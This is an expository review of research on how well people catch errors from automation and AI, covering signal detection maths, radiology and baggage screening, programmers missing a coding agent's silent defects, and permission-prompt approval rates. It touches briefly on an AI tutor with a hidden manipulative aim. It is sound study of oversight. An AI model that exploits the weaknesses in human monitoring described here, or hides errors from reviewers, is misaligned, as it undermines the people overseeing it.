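It makes sense to be stricter about rare targets. Suppose a share *p* of items contain a target. Before looking at an item, the odds against a target are (1 − *p*)/*p*, and an observer who wants to make as few errors as possible should report one only if the evidence outweighs those odds. In the standard model, evidence that lies *x* standard deviations above the neutral point, midway between the averages for targets and non-targets, multiplies the odds in favour of a target by e^(*d′x*). The best criterion is therefore

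ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*] / d′

standard deviations above the neutral point.

If d′ is 2 and half the items contain a target, the criterion is zero, and the observer finds 84% of targets and raises false alarms on 16% of the other items. If one item in a hundred contains a target, the criterion is 4.60/2, or 2.30, and she finds only about 10% of targets. Among 1,000 items, she misses nine of the ten targets and raises an average of about 0.5 false alarms. With a criterion of zero, she would find eight or nine of the targets but raise about 157 false alarms.

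This calculation treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss costs *K* times as much, the criterion becomes

ln[(1 − *p*)/(*pK*)] / d′.

The table shows the results for a d′ of 2 and a prevalence of 1%:

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best criterion | Targets found | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 1.15 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 50 | 0.34 | 74% | 9% |
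| 99 | 0 | 84% | 16% |

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the prevalence of cancer in breast screening at three or four cases per 1,000 women. At that prevalence, a neutral criterion would be best only if missing a cancer were 250 to 330 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman.

We can compare real people with this ideal, using the group of Fleck and Mitroff's participants who had no correction key. Their hit and false alarm rates imply a d′ of about 3.7 at every prevalence, which agrees with the finding that sensitivity stays the same. The last column shows how often an ideal observer with that d′ and equal costs would miss a tool:

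| Prevalence | False alarm rate | Tools missed | Ideal observer's misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70% | 10% | 3% |
| 10% | 0.22% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 0.06% | 31% | 21% |

As prevalence fell from 50% to 2%, people raised their criterion by 0.78, less than the ideal observer's 1.04, but they were too strict at every level. The experimenters had told them that it was imperative not to miss a tool, so they should have been more willing to report one than an observer who treated misses and false alarms as equally bad. Motor errors probably account for some of the gap. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards reduced the low-prevalence effect, so changing the payoffs can help.

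The formula may also explain why people caught nearly all the rare failures in the 1993 gauge experiment when they had no other task. Rarity reduces detection most when targets are hard to distinguish from everything else, and a displaced pointer is easy to see for anyone looking at it. With a d′ of 5, an ideal observer finds 94% of targets even at 1% prevalence.

### Radiologists and airport screeners

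Professionals show the effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers in normal work and a much smaller share in the later session.

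With 50 cancers, the margin of error on the 30% is about 13 percentage points either way. The two settings also differed in consequences as well as prevalence, because a false alarm in the clinic sends a real patient for further tests and one in a research session does not. The radiologists may have been more willing to report a cancer in the research session partly for that reason.

Gur and colleagues (2003) found that prevalence made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy, and Fleck and Mitroff cited this as a sign that radiology might be unaffected by the problem. However, Gur and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which reflects how well a reader separates diseased from healthy cases across all possible criteria. A change in criterion alone would not change this area, so the two studies do not necessarily conflict.

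In another study by Wolfe's group, newly trained airport screeners looked at five sets of X-rayed bags, with weapons rare in all but the fourth. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that they detected threats better in the fourth set and that the improvement carried over into the fifth. Wolfe's group had earlier tried seven remedies on volunteers, including forced delays and searching in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. A lower criterion produces both effects. Airports use a related method, inserting fake threat images among real bags.

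### Computer-aided detection of rare cancers

Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on a scan. Kunar and colleagues tested how these marks affect searches for rare cancers by drawing a red box on some mammograms. Of every 100 images with cancer, 60 had a box around the cancer, 20 had a box in the wrong place, and 20 had no box. About a quarter of the images without cancer also had a box. The participants, who were not radiologists, knew that the box could be wrong.

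In one pair of experiments, people searched for a single cancer, and in another pair, for any of several cancerous or benign masses. The table shows the share of cancers they missed when 2% of images contained one. The last two columns combine the separate rates in proportion to how often each kind of image appeared:

| | No aid | Box on the cancer | Box elsewhere | No box | All cancers, with aid | False alarms, without and with aid |
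|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One known cancer | 10.2% | 5.6% | 14.8% | 25.8% | 11.5% | 0.2%, 2.2% |
| Several kinds of mass | 20.0% | 3.0% | 24.4% | 16.3% | 9.9% | 13.1%, 35.9% |

When people knew exactly what to look for, the aid did not reduce misses overall, because they missed fewer of the cancers it marked correctly but more of the others. Kunar and colleagues attribute the additional misses to overreliance: people depended on the aid's box instead of their own search.

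Part of this may have been sensible, because an unmarked image had only a 0.5% chance of containing cancer, compared with 2% for images in general. But a stricter criterion should have reduced false alarms, and people with the aid raised more of them, even on unmarked images. They seem to have searched less carefully. They may also have been more tired or bored, because they looked at 5,000 images over several sessions, while the group without the aid saw 1,000.

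With several kinds of mass, the aid halved the share of cancers missed but almost tripled false alarms. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from people becoming more willing to report a mass. The comparisons are between separate experiments with 24 people each, so the exact differences are uncertain.

In her 2022 study, Kunar tested when to show the boxes, with cancers in 10% of images. People missed 26% of cancers when the boxes appeared with the image, and 32% when they could ask for the boxes after giving a first answer. They asked on only 34% of trials. The false alarm rate was 30% when the boxes appeared with the image and 17% when people could ask for them. In a second experiment, the software always showed its boxes after the first answer, and people missed fewer cancers than when the boxes appeared immediately, with no increase in false alarms.

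That order may make the first reading less thorough. Kunar cites eye-tracking research by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people covered less of the image on the first reading when they knew the computer's marks would follow. Warning people about the software's mistakes also has limited value. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, strong warnings reduced false alarms at both high and low prevalence, but reduced misses only when cancers were common.

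### Labelling rare events for AI

Companies often pay many people to label images and then train AI systems on the labels. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the important label is rare. Participants decided whether a white blood cell was a blast, which the researchers described to them as a cancerous cell.

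They first reanalysed two experiments with 96 students, who knew what share of the cells in each block were blasts and got no feedback after practice. One experiment used prevalences of 25%, 50% and 75%, and the other used 10%, 50% and 90%. In both, the miss rate fell and the false alarm rate rose as blasts became more common. The average student missed 51.1% of blasts at 10% prevalence, and the false alarm rate was above 50% at 90% prevalence. An ideal observer with a d′ of 2 who treated misses and false alarms as equally bad would miss 54% of blasts at 10% prevalence, so the students' miss rate alone does not show that they used the evidence poorly.

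Companies commonly ask several people to label each image and take the majority answer. This helps if most people are right. If each of three people has a chance *q* of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

*q*³ + 3*q*²(1 − *q*),

which is lower than *q* whenever *q* is below one half. A blast that 30% of people miss will get past a majority of seven only about 13% of the time, but one that 70% miss will get past them 87% of the time. In the students' data, majority votes reduced misses and false alarms in most conditions. They made misses worse at 10% prevalence and false alarms worse at 90%, and adding more voters increased the damage.

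Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app where people label medical images in contests for small cash prizes. Users got feedback on a third of the images. Of the images without feedback, 20% showed blasts. The researchers randomly divided users into four groups. For two groups, 20% of the feedback images showed blasts, and for the other two, 50% did. Within each pair, one group answered yes or no and the other gave a probability.

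When blasts made up 20% of the feedback, individuals missed about 35–40% of the blasts among the other images and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the healthy cells. Balanced feedback made people miss fewer blasts but raise more false alarms, which can increase the total number of errors. In 1,000 images with 200 blasts, lowering the miss rate by one percentage point prevents two errors, while raising the false alarm rate by one point adds eight. Balanced feedback is therefore most useful when misses are much more harmful than false alarms.

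Asking for probabilities also helped. When the researchers pooled nine yes-or-no answers per image, the group whose feedback contained 20% blasts missed 28% of blasts. Averaging nine probability estimates instead gave a much lower miss rate. A person who thinks a cell is 40% likely to be a blast would probably answer "no", so their uncertainty would not show up in a count of votes.

The largest improvement came from correcting the probabilities with the formula

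ln[*f* / (1 − *f*)] = *α* ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] + *β*,

where *p* is the original probability and *f* the corrected one. The researchers chose *α* and *β* to fit the images with known answers. A larger *α* makes judgements more extreme, and a positive *β* raises them all.

Correcting each person's answers separately raised the individual miss rate to nearly 60%. Averaging the nine corrected answers and then correcting that average reduced misses to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. In 1,000 images with 200 blasts, that would be about 18 misses and 24 false alarms.

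The second correction was necessary because averaging cautious estimates gives a result that is too cautious. When only 20% of cells are blasts, someone who puts the probability of a blast at 35% has seen some evidence of one. If three well-calibrated people independently see that much evidence, the probability should be about 71%, but their average is still 35%. In the experiment, about three-quarters of the images with an average estimate between 29% and 43% were blasts.

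The bias mostly carried over to image-recognition networks trained on the labels. Networks trained on the yes-or-no labels from the group with 20% blasts in its feedback missed 24% of blasts, slightly fewer than the labels did. Networks trained on the fully corrected labels had the lowest miss rate in that condition. The correction requires a set of images with trustworthy answers, which a company may not have for a new problem. The experiment also covered only one kind of image.

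### When the rare target is a machine's error

In the bottling plant, the camera passes 9,811 bottles, 10 of them cracked. If the worker checking them has a d′ of 2 and the two kinds of error are equally bad, her best strategy catches fewer than 1% of the cracked bottles. With a neutral criterion, she would catch 84% but also remove about 1,560 sound bottles. If better lighting raised her d′ to 4, her best strategy would catch 61% and remove only about one sound bottle. Making errors easier to see can therefore help much more than telling people to be more suspicious.

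The miss rates from these experiments may not apply to checking automated diagnoses. A knife in an X-ray is easy to recognize once someone finds it, but a checker may have to work out the right diagnosis herself to notice a wrong one, so her sensitivity could be much lower than that of a person searching for tools.

Machine errors also vary in form, and people may miss an unusual kind of error even if errors as a whole are fairly common. In *How did I miss that?*, people searched for specific objects and for anything belonging to certain categories. When both kinds of target were equally common, people missed 23% of the category targets and 9% of the specific ones. When the category targets were rarer, they missed 37.5% and 5%. Players of a phone game about airport security found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than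 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

The problem might be milder outside the laboratory, because supervisors of machines seldom get prompt feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger criterion shift in experiments where people learned after every trial whether they were right. Without feedback, people sorting items into categories sometimes shift the other way and widen a category as its members become rarer. A checker who rarely sees a serious error might then start to report trivial ones. But the students labelling blood cells got no feedback in the main experiment and still missed half the blasts at 10% prevalence, perhaps because they knew how rare blasts were.

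Unlike a person searching luggage, a person checking a machine usually starts with the machine's answer and can approve it without looking. Participants in the search experiments could not do this because they had to give their own answer for every image.

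## People checking highly accurate AI

Researchers have run few experiments that could show whether the older findings hold for current AI. A good test would give separate groups AI systems with different error rates and count how many of the AI's errors each group caught. Most of the relevant studies from 2025 and 2026 instead used a single error rate, often a high one.

Two recent papers varied the error rate but did not observe people. In *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an AI model reviewed AI-written briefs against company filings. When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose. When the prompt gave a rate ten times too low, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. This result supports the logic of checking less when errors seem rare, but not the claim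 that people do so. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* simulated clinicians, and its assumptions made their reliance on the AI rise by only about 8 percentage points as accuracy rose from 50% to 90%.

### Programmers overseeing an agent

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as writing, running and correcting code, with little human input. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills use a coding agent for six short programming tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code that visibly failed the supplied tests for another, and code with a silent defect for the third, which passed the tests but broke one of the task's requirements. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the tests covered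 only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, but people who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more to check the code than run the required tests, but in about half the tasks they never produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge with an equal refund would expose this, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not. In five tasks, participants produced revealing evidence but did not recognise what it meant, like the students in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment who opened the right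 readings and still accepted a wrong diagnosis.

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure prompts closer checking, which may fade after a single success, though they call the evidence preliminary. The 9% figure comes from only six people. Tasks also varied in difficulty, with fix rates from 8% to 75%, but the difference between the 50% and 9% rates remained significant after adjusting for this.

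Fading watchfulness alone also doesn't explain a rate as low as 9%. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round, so people whose extra watchfulness had worn off should have returned to roughly that level. A success after a failure may be especially reassuring, or these six people may have done badly for some other reason.

After the first round, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and their fix rate rose from 28% to 51% in the second. They checked about as often as before but interpreted their findings more accurately. Feedback on missed errors may therefore have a more lasting effect than an obvious failure, though practice could also explain the improvement.

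The agent was not highly accurate, since its first attempt was wrong in four of every six tasks. People missed most of the silent defects even though they had not seen a long run of good work that could have made them complacent. Their main difficulty seems to have been knowing what to test.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes a test in which errors were much rarer. Claude Code is a coding agent that can ask for permission before each action. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor, and partway through each session one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

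Fatigue may have contributed to that decline, which looks like the effect of a long run without errors, and the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked through fastest. The testers also had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own code. Anthropic had a commercial reason to present manual approval as weak, because it was introducing an automated replacement.

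Better displays don't necessarily make people more accurate when they check an AI's work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of an agent that operates a computer. People missed small but important errors when they read a detailed list of the agent's steps. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

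### Questions on which the AI is unsure

One way to use people's time well is to send them only the cases where the AI is unsure. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on questions about specialist knowledge, searchable facts, long texts and deceptive behaviour by AI. They selected the questions on which the model was least confident. Online workers answered these either alone or after seeing the model's two most likely answers with short explanations. The table shows how often each was right on the 122 test questions:

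| | AI right (46 questions) | AI wrong (76 questions) | All 122 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| People shown two AI answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| AI alone | 100% | 0% | 37.7% |

The suggestions helped significantly where the AI was right but not where it was wrong. People adopted an AI suggestion 61% of the time even when the AI's main answer was wrong, which Xu and colleagues interpret as overreliance. However, people found these questions hard to begin with, and they did at least as well on them with the suggestions as without. So on average, the suggestions did not stop people from catching errors they would have caught alone.

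The same overlap in errors appears in the wider test set, where the AI was wrong on about 31% of questions. On 8.9% of all questions, the AI was wrong but the majority of people were right, so people could have corrected roughly 29% of the AI's errors. They could have corrected about half if their errors had been independent of the AI's, because they were right on half the questions overall. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) makes the same argument about doctors and language models, that a second reader improves safety only if it does not fail on the same cases for the same reasons.

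Xu and colleagues also found that the model's confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers about deception from wrong ones. A system that sends people the low-confidence cases would therefore miss many errors in a category where oversight matters a great deal. Their participants were not specialists, and experts might have caught more errors.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the wrong ratings and wrongly disagreed with 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of 2-point errors and 55% of 4-point errors.

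Those rates would make checking a very accurate system frustrating. If 100 of 1,000 ratings were wrong, the experts would catch 44 errors and raise 90 false alarms. If only 10 were wrong, they would catch about 4 and raise 99 false alarms. An expert who learned that her objections were seldom correct might reasonably stop objecting and catch even fewer errors.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

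An earlier experiment did vary the AI's accuracy. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés. The recruiters worked with an AI that was about 99%, 85% or 75% accurate, or without AI, according to the HBS AI Institute. They had to judge applicants' mathematical ability, using data from an international test of adult skills (Collins, 2024, *Human-AI collaboration*).

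According to Big Think, recruiters with the higher-quality AI spent less time and effort on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and did worse than those with the lower-quality AI. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) reports that the recruiters who benefited from the lower-quality AI were the more experienced ones.

The reduced effort fits both Dell'Acqua's model and the older research on complacency, but the worse performance is harder to explain. A group that copied an 85% accurate AI every time would score 85% on the same measure. A group with a 75% accurate AI would have to correct more than two-fifths of its AI's errors to beat that, even if it never changed a right answer to a wrong one. If neither group reached 85%, the recruiters with the better AI must have lost accuracy by overruling it, which would be disuse. Collins asks in his title whether the collaboration is better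 when the human is asleep.

Later work has not settled this. *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) describes two field experiments in which recruiters saw reports from AI-led interviews. Candidates shortlisted using the reports passed the final human interview 17.5 to 20 percentage points more often than candidates shortlisted from résumés alone. The estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 8.5 and 11.8 points. The reports also gave recruiters new information, and the experiments did not compare better AI with worse AI.

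Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon instead studied the incentives in theory. They found that the pay needed to keep people checking rises sharply as AI errors become rarer, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder*. For example, if a worker values the effort of each check at 2 and checking catches 80% of errors, a firm that pays only for errors caught must offer at least 50 per error when 5% of outputs are wrong, but 500 when 0.5% are.

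### Breast screening

Wrong advice can mislead even experienced doctors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong.

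People may also recognise the right answer and still follow the AI when it is wrong. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists sometimes saw a wrong AI estimate of a patient's cancer risk. Even when they put the mammogram in the right diagnostic category, they still changed their recommendation to follow the wrong estimate in 19.4% of cases. By contrast, the experts in *EduPanel* rarely changed their own ratings, whether or not they disagreed with the AI.

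The table compares how often people got the right result when the AI was wrong:

| Study | People | Share of AI output that was wrong | People right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | 67% (half of it visibly) | 39% of silent defects |
| Xu and colleagues | online workers | 62% | 25% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 30%, after 10 correct cases | 20–46%, depending on experience |
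| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | one command per session | 14% |

Only Anthropic's test made errors rare, and its testers caught a smaller share of the errors than people in the other tests did. The tasks and people differed too much between tests for this to show that rarity was the cause.

A randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden, with about 106,000 women, had much more favourable results, which Gommers and colleagues published in full in January 2026. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without AI, and raised no more false alarms. The share of cancers missed was therefore about a quarter lower with AI. Interim results had also shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

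This trial provides stronger evidence about patients than any of the smaller experiments, because it comes from real screening with real consequences. It also shows that AI can improve the overall result even if radiologists miss some of its errors. The benefit to women is still somewhat uncertain, because cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial compared two ways of organising screening, so its results do not show what share of the AI's own misses the radiologists caught.

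### Records from real use

AI developers' records show that people give coding agents more freedom as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's figures from February 2026, new users of Claude Code let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 or more sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

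Their supervision did not necessarily get worse. A programmer who ignores routine commands and interrupts when the agent heads the wrong way may be using her attention well. But the records do not show how many errors users failed to interrupt. According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's report of these figures, users have to approve every action by default, so some of the change may reflect people adjusting the settings to suit themselves. People who disliked the tool may also have left before reaching 750 sessions.

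Interventions by Anthropic staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The agent may have needed less correction, or the staff may have noticed fewer of its errors.

Approval rates are ambiguous evidence of how carefully people check an AI's work. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many click without reading, but a careful user would also approve nearly all the requests if nearly all of them were safe. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, but this figure does not measure how well they catch errors, since they can also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach.

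Records of code review suggest that people examine each change less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed software projects from 224 organisations. People formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that showed one. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 64% fewer comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes, and 54% fewer on other changes, than they had written on all changes in early 2024.

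Trust in AI probably doesn't explain the whole decline, because reviewers also commented less on changes with no detectable AI involvement. Reviewers may have had more to read, or some AI-written changes may have gone undetected. Longer changes would also reduce comments per thousand lines, even if reviewers left as many comments on each change as before.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. The developers reached it after ten months. Each reviewer then handled about twice as many changes, and human reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. Automated reviews soon covered more changes than human reviews did.

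The share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise. Reverts per developer grew by a factor of about 1.4, while all changes grew by a factor of about 1.8. Fixes made after changes went into the product also stayed flat. This is some evidence against a large fall in quality. Automated reviewers may have caught errors that people used to catch.

Reverts are a weak measure of missed errors. A developer reverts a change only after somebody notices a problem and traces it to that change, and only if undoing the change is easier than fixing it. A security flaw can go unnoticed for years. Once other code depends on a faulty change, undoing it may break things that work, so developers repair it instead.

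The revert rate can stay the same while the defect rate rises. Suppose 4% of changes contain a defect and developers revert a quarter of those, so the revert rate is 1%. If the defect rate doubles to 8% but developers revert only an eighth of the defective changes, the revert rate is still 1%. Less careful review could cause both shifts, by letting more defects in and leaving fewer people who understand the code well enough to trace them. Changes made near the end of the study also had little time to cause visible problems. Independent experts could measure defects better by inspecting a random sample of accepted changes from before and after the target.

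### How AI output differs from a failing gauge

The software in the gauge experiments did one job, so a single reliability figure described it fairly well. A language model answers questions about law, cooking and computer code, and may be much better at some subjects than others. Suppose it is right 98% of the time overall, with 99.5% accuracy on 90% of questions and 84.5% on the rest, which concern one unfamiliar topic. A user could see hundreds of correct answers on familiar topics and learn almost nothing about the model's accuracy on the unfamiliar one.

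Errors that cluster in this way are easier to manage if people know where the clusters are. In the example, about 78% of all errors fall in a tenth of the answers, so someone who checked only those answers could catch most of the errors with a tenth of the work. Xu and colleagues found some such clusters in conversations where an AI tutor had a hidden aim. People caught attempts at social manipulation that the checking model missed, such as steering a user towards revealing a researcher's email address, while the model caught technical threats that people missed, such as suspicious links. In ordinary use, nobody may have identified the clusters, and a new version of a model can change where they occur.

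A mammography system is more like the gauges. It answers one kind of question, and researchers can measure its errors over tens of thousands of similar cases. We can therefore infer little from the Swedish result about how well people would supervise a general-purpose assistant.

A wrong answer from a language model can also look just like a right one, whereas anyone who looked could see a displaced pointer. *Augmentation or erosion?* raised the concern that fluent, confident language makes people accept more errors, but found no study that tested this directly.

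*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared different kinds of supporting information for judging AI-generated answers, including the source document and an explanation written by a language model. People were worse at detecting AI errors when they had the explanation. They trusted the explanation no more than the other information, but it seemed to raise their trust in the AI that had written the answers.

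Checking can also take as long as doing the work, whereas a glance at a gauge takes about a second. Lijo calculates that if an expert reviews every output on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks, GPT-5 can make the work at most 3.6 times as fast, because reviewing alone takes about 28% as long as doing the task by hand. A more accurate model would not raise this limit unless people reviewed less. Checking only a sample of outputs would save time, but errors in the others would be missed.

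The limit is lower when the checker has to reconstruct the reasoning. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Real sessions can also contain far more material than these short programs. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that each user instruction led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output on average. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, so they had to judge many choices they had not made.

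The original mistake may also occur long before its effects appear. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The mistakes typically entered about a fifth of the way through, and two-thirds of the run typically passed before the failure showed. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the mistake appeared before the failure, but usually no agent acted on it. A person who reads only the final answer would not see that evidence, and finding it in the full record may require reading dozens of steps.

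## Whether a better machine and a less watchful person fail less often together

People may catch a smaller share of a better machine's errors and still let fewer through, as happened with the bottling plant's improved camera. With reliability *r* and failure detection rate *d*, the share of problems that gets past both the machine and the person is

(1 − *r*)(1 − *d*).

In the 1993 gauge experiment, people caught 33% of failures with constant reliability and 82% with variable reliability. Those averages give a rough result for each schedule:

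| Schedule | Malfunctions the software left | Share of those the person missed | Malfunctions that got past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant high | 12.5% | 67% | 8% |
| Constant low | 43.75% | 67% | 29% |
| Variable | 28.1% on average | 18% | 5% |

The table assumes that everyone within a condition caught the same share of the malfunctions the software missed. On that assumption, fewer malfunctions got past both the software and the person in the variable condition than in the constant-high condition, even though the variable software missed more than twice as many. The constant-high group would have had to catch 60% of the malfunctions its software missed to do equally well.

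Parasuraman and colleagues also scored the software and the person together, and found that they did better when the software's reliability varied, especially after the automation shut down. During a shutdown *r* is zero, so detection depends entirely on the person. Their warning that complacency could limit even a 99% reliable system makes most sense for such breakdowns, because in normal running the system leaves at most 1% of problems for anyone to miss.

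The two constant groups may not have been equally watchful. In their replication, Bagheri and Jamieson found much better detection at constant low reliability than at constant high. To illustrate, if the low group caught 82% of the malfunctions its software missed and the high group caught 33%, both figures borrowed from the 1993 study, about 7.9% of all malfunctions would get past the low group and its software. About 8.4% would get past the high group, even though its software made less than a third as many errors.

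### How much less watchful a person can afford to be

Suppose a new machine makes errors 1/*k* as often as the old one. If the person used to miss a share *m* of the errors and now misses *m*′, the total gets worse only when

*m*′ > *k* × *m*.

So if the machine's errors fall by half, the person can miss up to twice as large a share before more problems get through.

If a machine is 90% reliable and its supervisor catches 80% of its failures, about 2% of problems get through. With a 99% reliable machine and a supervisor who catches 34%, the detection rate for the single miss on the near-perfect search feeds, about 0.7% get through. These figures come from different settings, one of them invented, so they only illustrate the arithmetic. In this example, the better machine would let fewer problems through even with nobody watching, since it misses only 1% of them.

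The next table gives the lowest detection rate at which the total is no worse than before:

| Detection with the old machine | Errors halved | Errors cut to a fifth | Errors cut to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 75% | 50% |
| 80% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A small improvement in the machine is therefore most likely to increase uncaught errors where the person was already catching nearly all of them. If the machine makes half as many errors but the person's catch rate falls from 95% to below 90%, more errors get through than before.

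By this rule, higher reliability would have reduced combined failures in most of the experiments on reliability level. In Singh, Tiwari and Singh's study, people caught 59% of failures when the automation was 25% reliable. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, people caught 41% when it was 87.5% reliable. Between the two, the machine's errors fell by a factor of six while the share people missed rose by a factor of only 1.4, so the share of malfunctions that got past both would have dropped from about 31% to 7%.

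The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study are the main exception, because they did worse with the better AI. If the study compared AI that was 75% accurate with AI that was 85% accurate, the AI's errors fell by a factor of only 1.67. Recruiters who missed half of the weaker AI's errors would then have lost the whole benefit of the better AI if they missed more than 83% of its errors.

### Errors that the person and the machine share

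The formula is exact only if *d* is the person's detection rate on the cases the machine gets wrong. People often use her accuracy on all cases instead, which assumes she and the machine make errors independently.

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, multiplied error rates in this way to argue that a modestly accurate AI can still make laboratories safer. If a researcher spots 80% of hazards and an AI spots 70%, together they miss 20% × 30%, or 6%. If the researcher is tired and spots only half, together they miss 15%. Radpour recognised that correlated errors are the most dangerous case, but expected an advisory AI's errors to be largely unrelated to lapses in human attention.

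The result depends heavily on that expectation. With the same two accuracies, the share of hazards that both miss could be anything from 0% to 20%. At 20%, the AI would miss every hazard that the researcher misses, so it would add nothing. The calculation also assumes that the researcher acts on every correct warning.

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi built an earlier model, in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, to estimate how often a person with a computer aid would fail when reading X-ray films for cancer. They focused on whether the person and the aid tended to fail on the same films.

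If the person is wrong in a share *a* of cases, the machine in a share *b*, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, both are wrong in a share

*ab* + *ρ*√[*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)].

The second term is the covariance of the errors, which *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) calls "excess joint error". Even a weak correlation makes this term large compared with *ab*. If the machine and the person are each wrong 10% of the time, they are wrong together in 1% of cases when their errors are independent and in 3.7% when the correlation is 0.3.

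*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of fake legal evidence, measured correlations of about that size. People and four AI models judged 999 images. People's correctness on an image correlated weakly with each model's (0.26 to 0.34), but the models correlated strongly with each other (0.66 to 0.84). At a correlation of 0.75, two checkers who are each wrong 10% of the time would both be wrong in 7.8% of cases. On such images, a person would be a more useful second check than another equally accurate model, though less useful than multiplying the error rates would suggest.

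The failures overlap partly because some cases are hard for everyone. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 independently written versions of a program. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. The paper also cites evidence that breast lesions that are difficult for radiologists tend to be difficult for AI.

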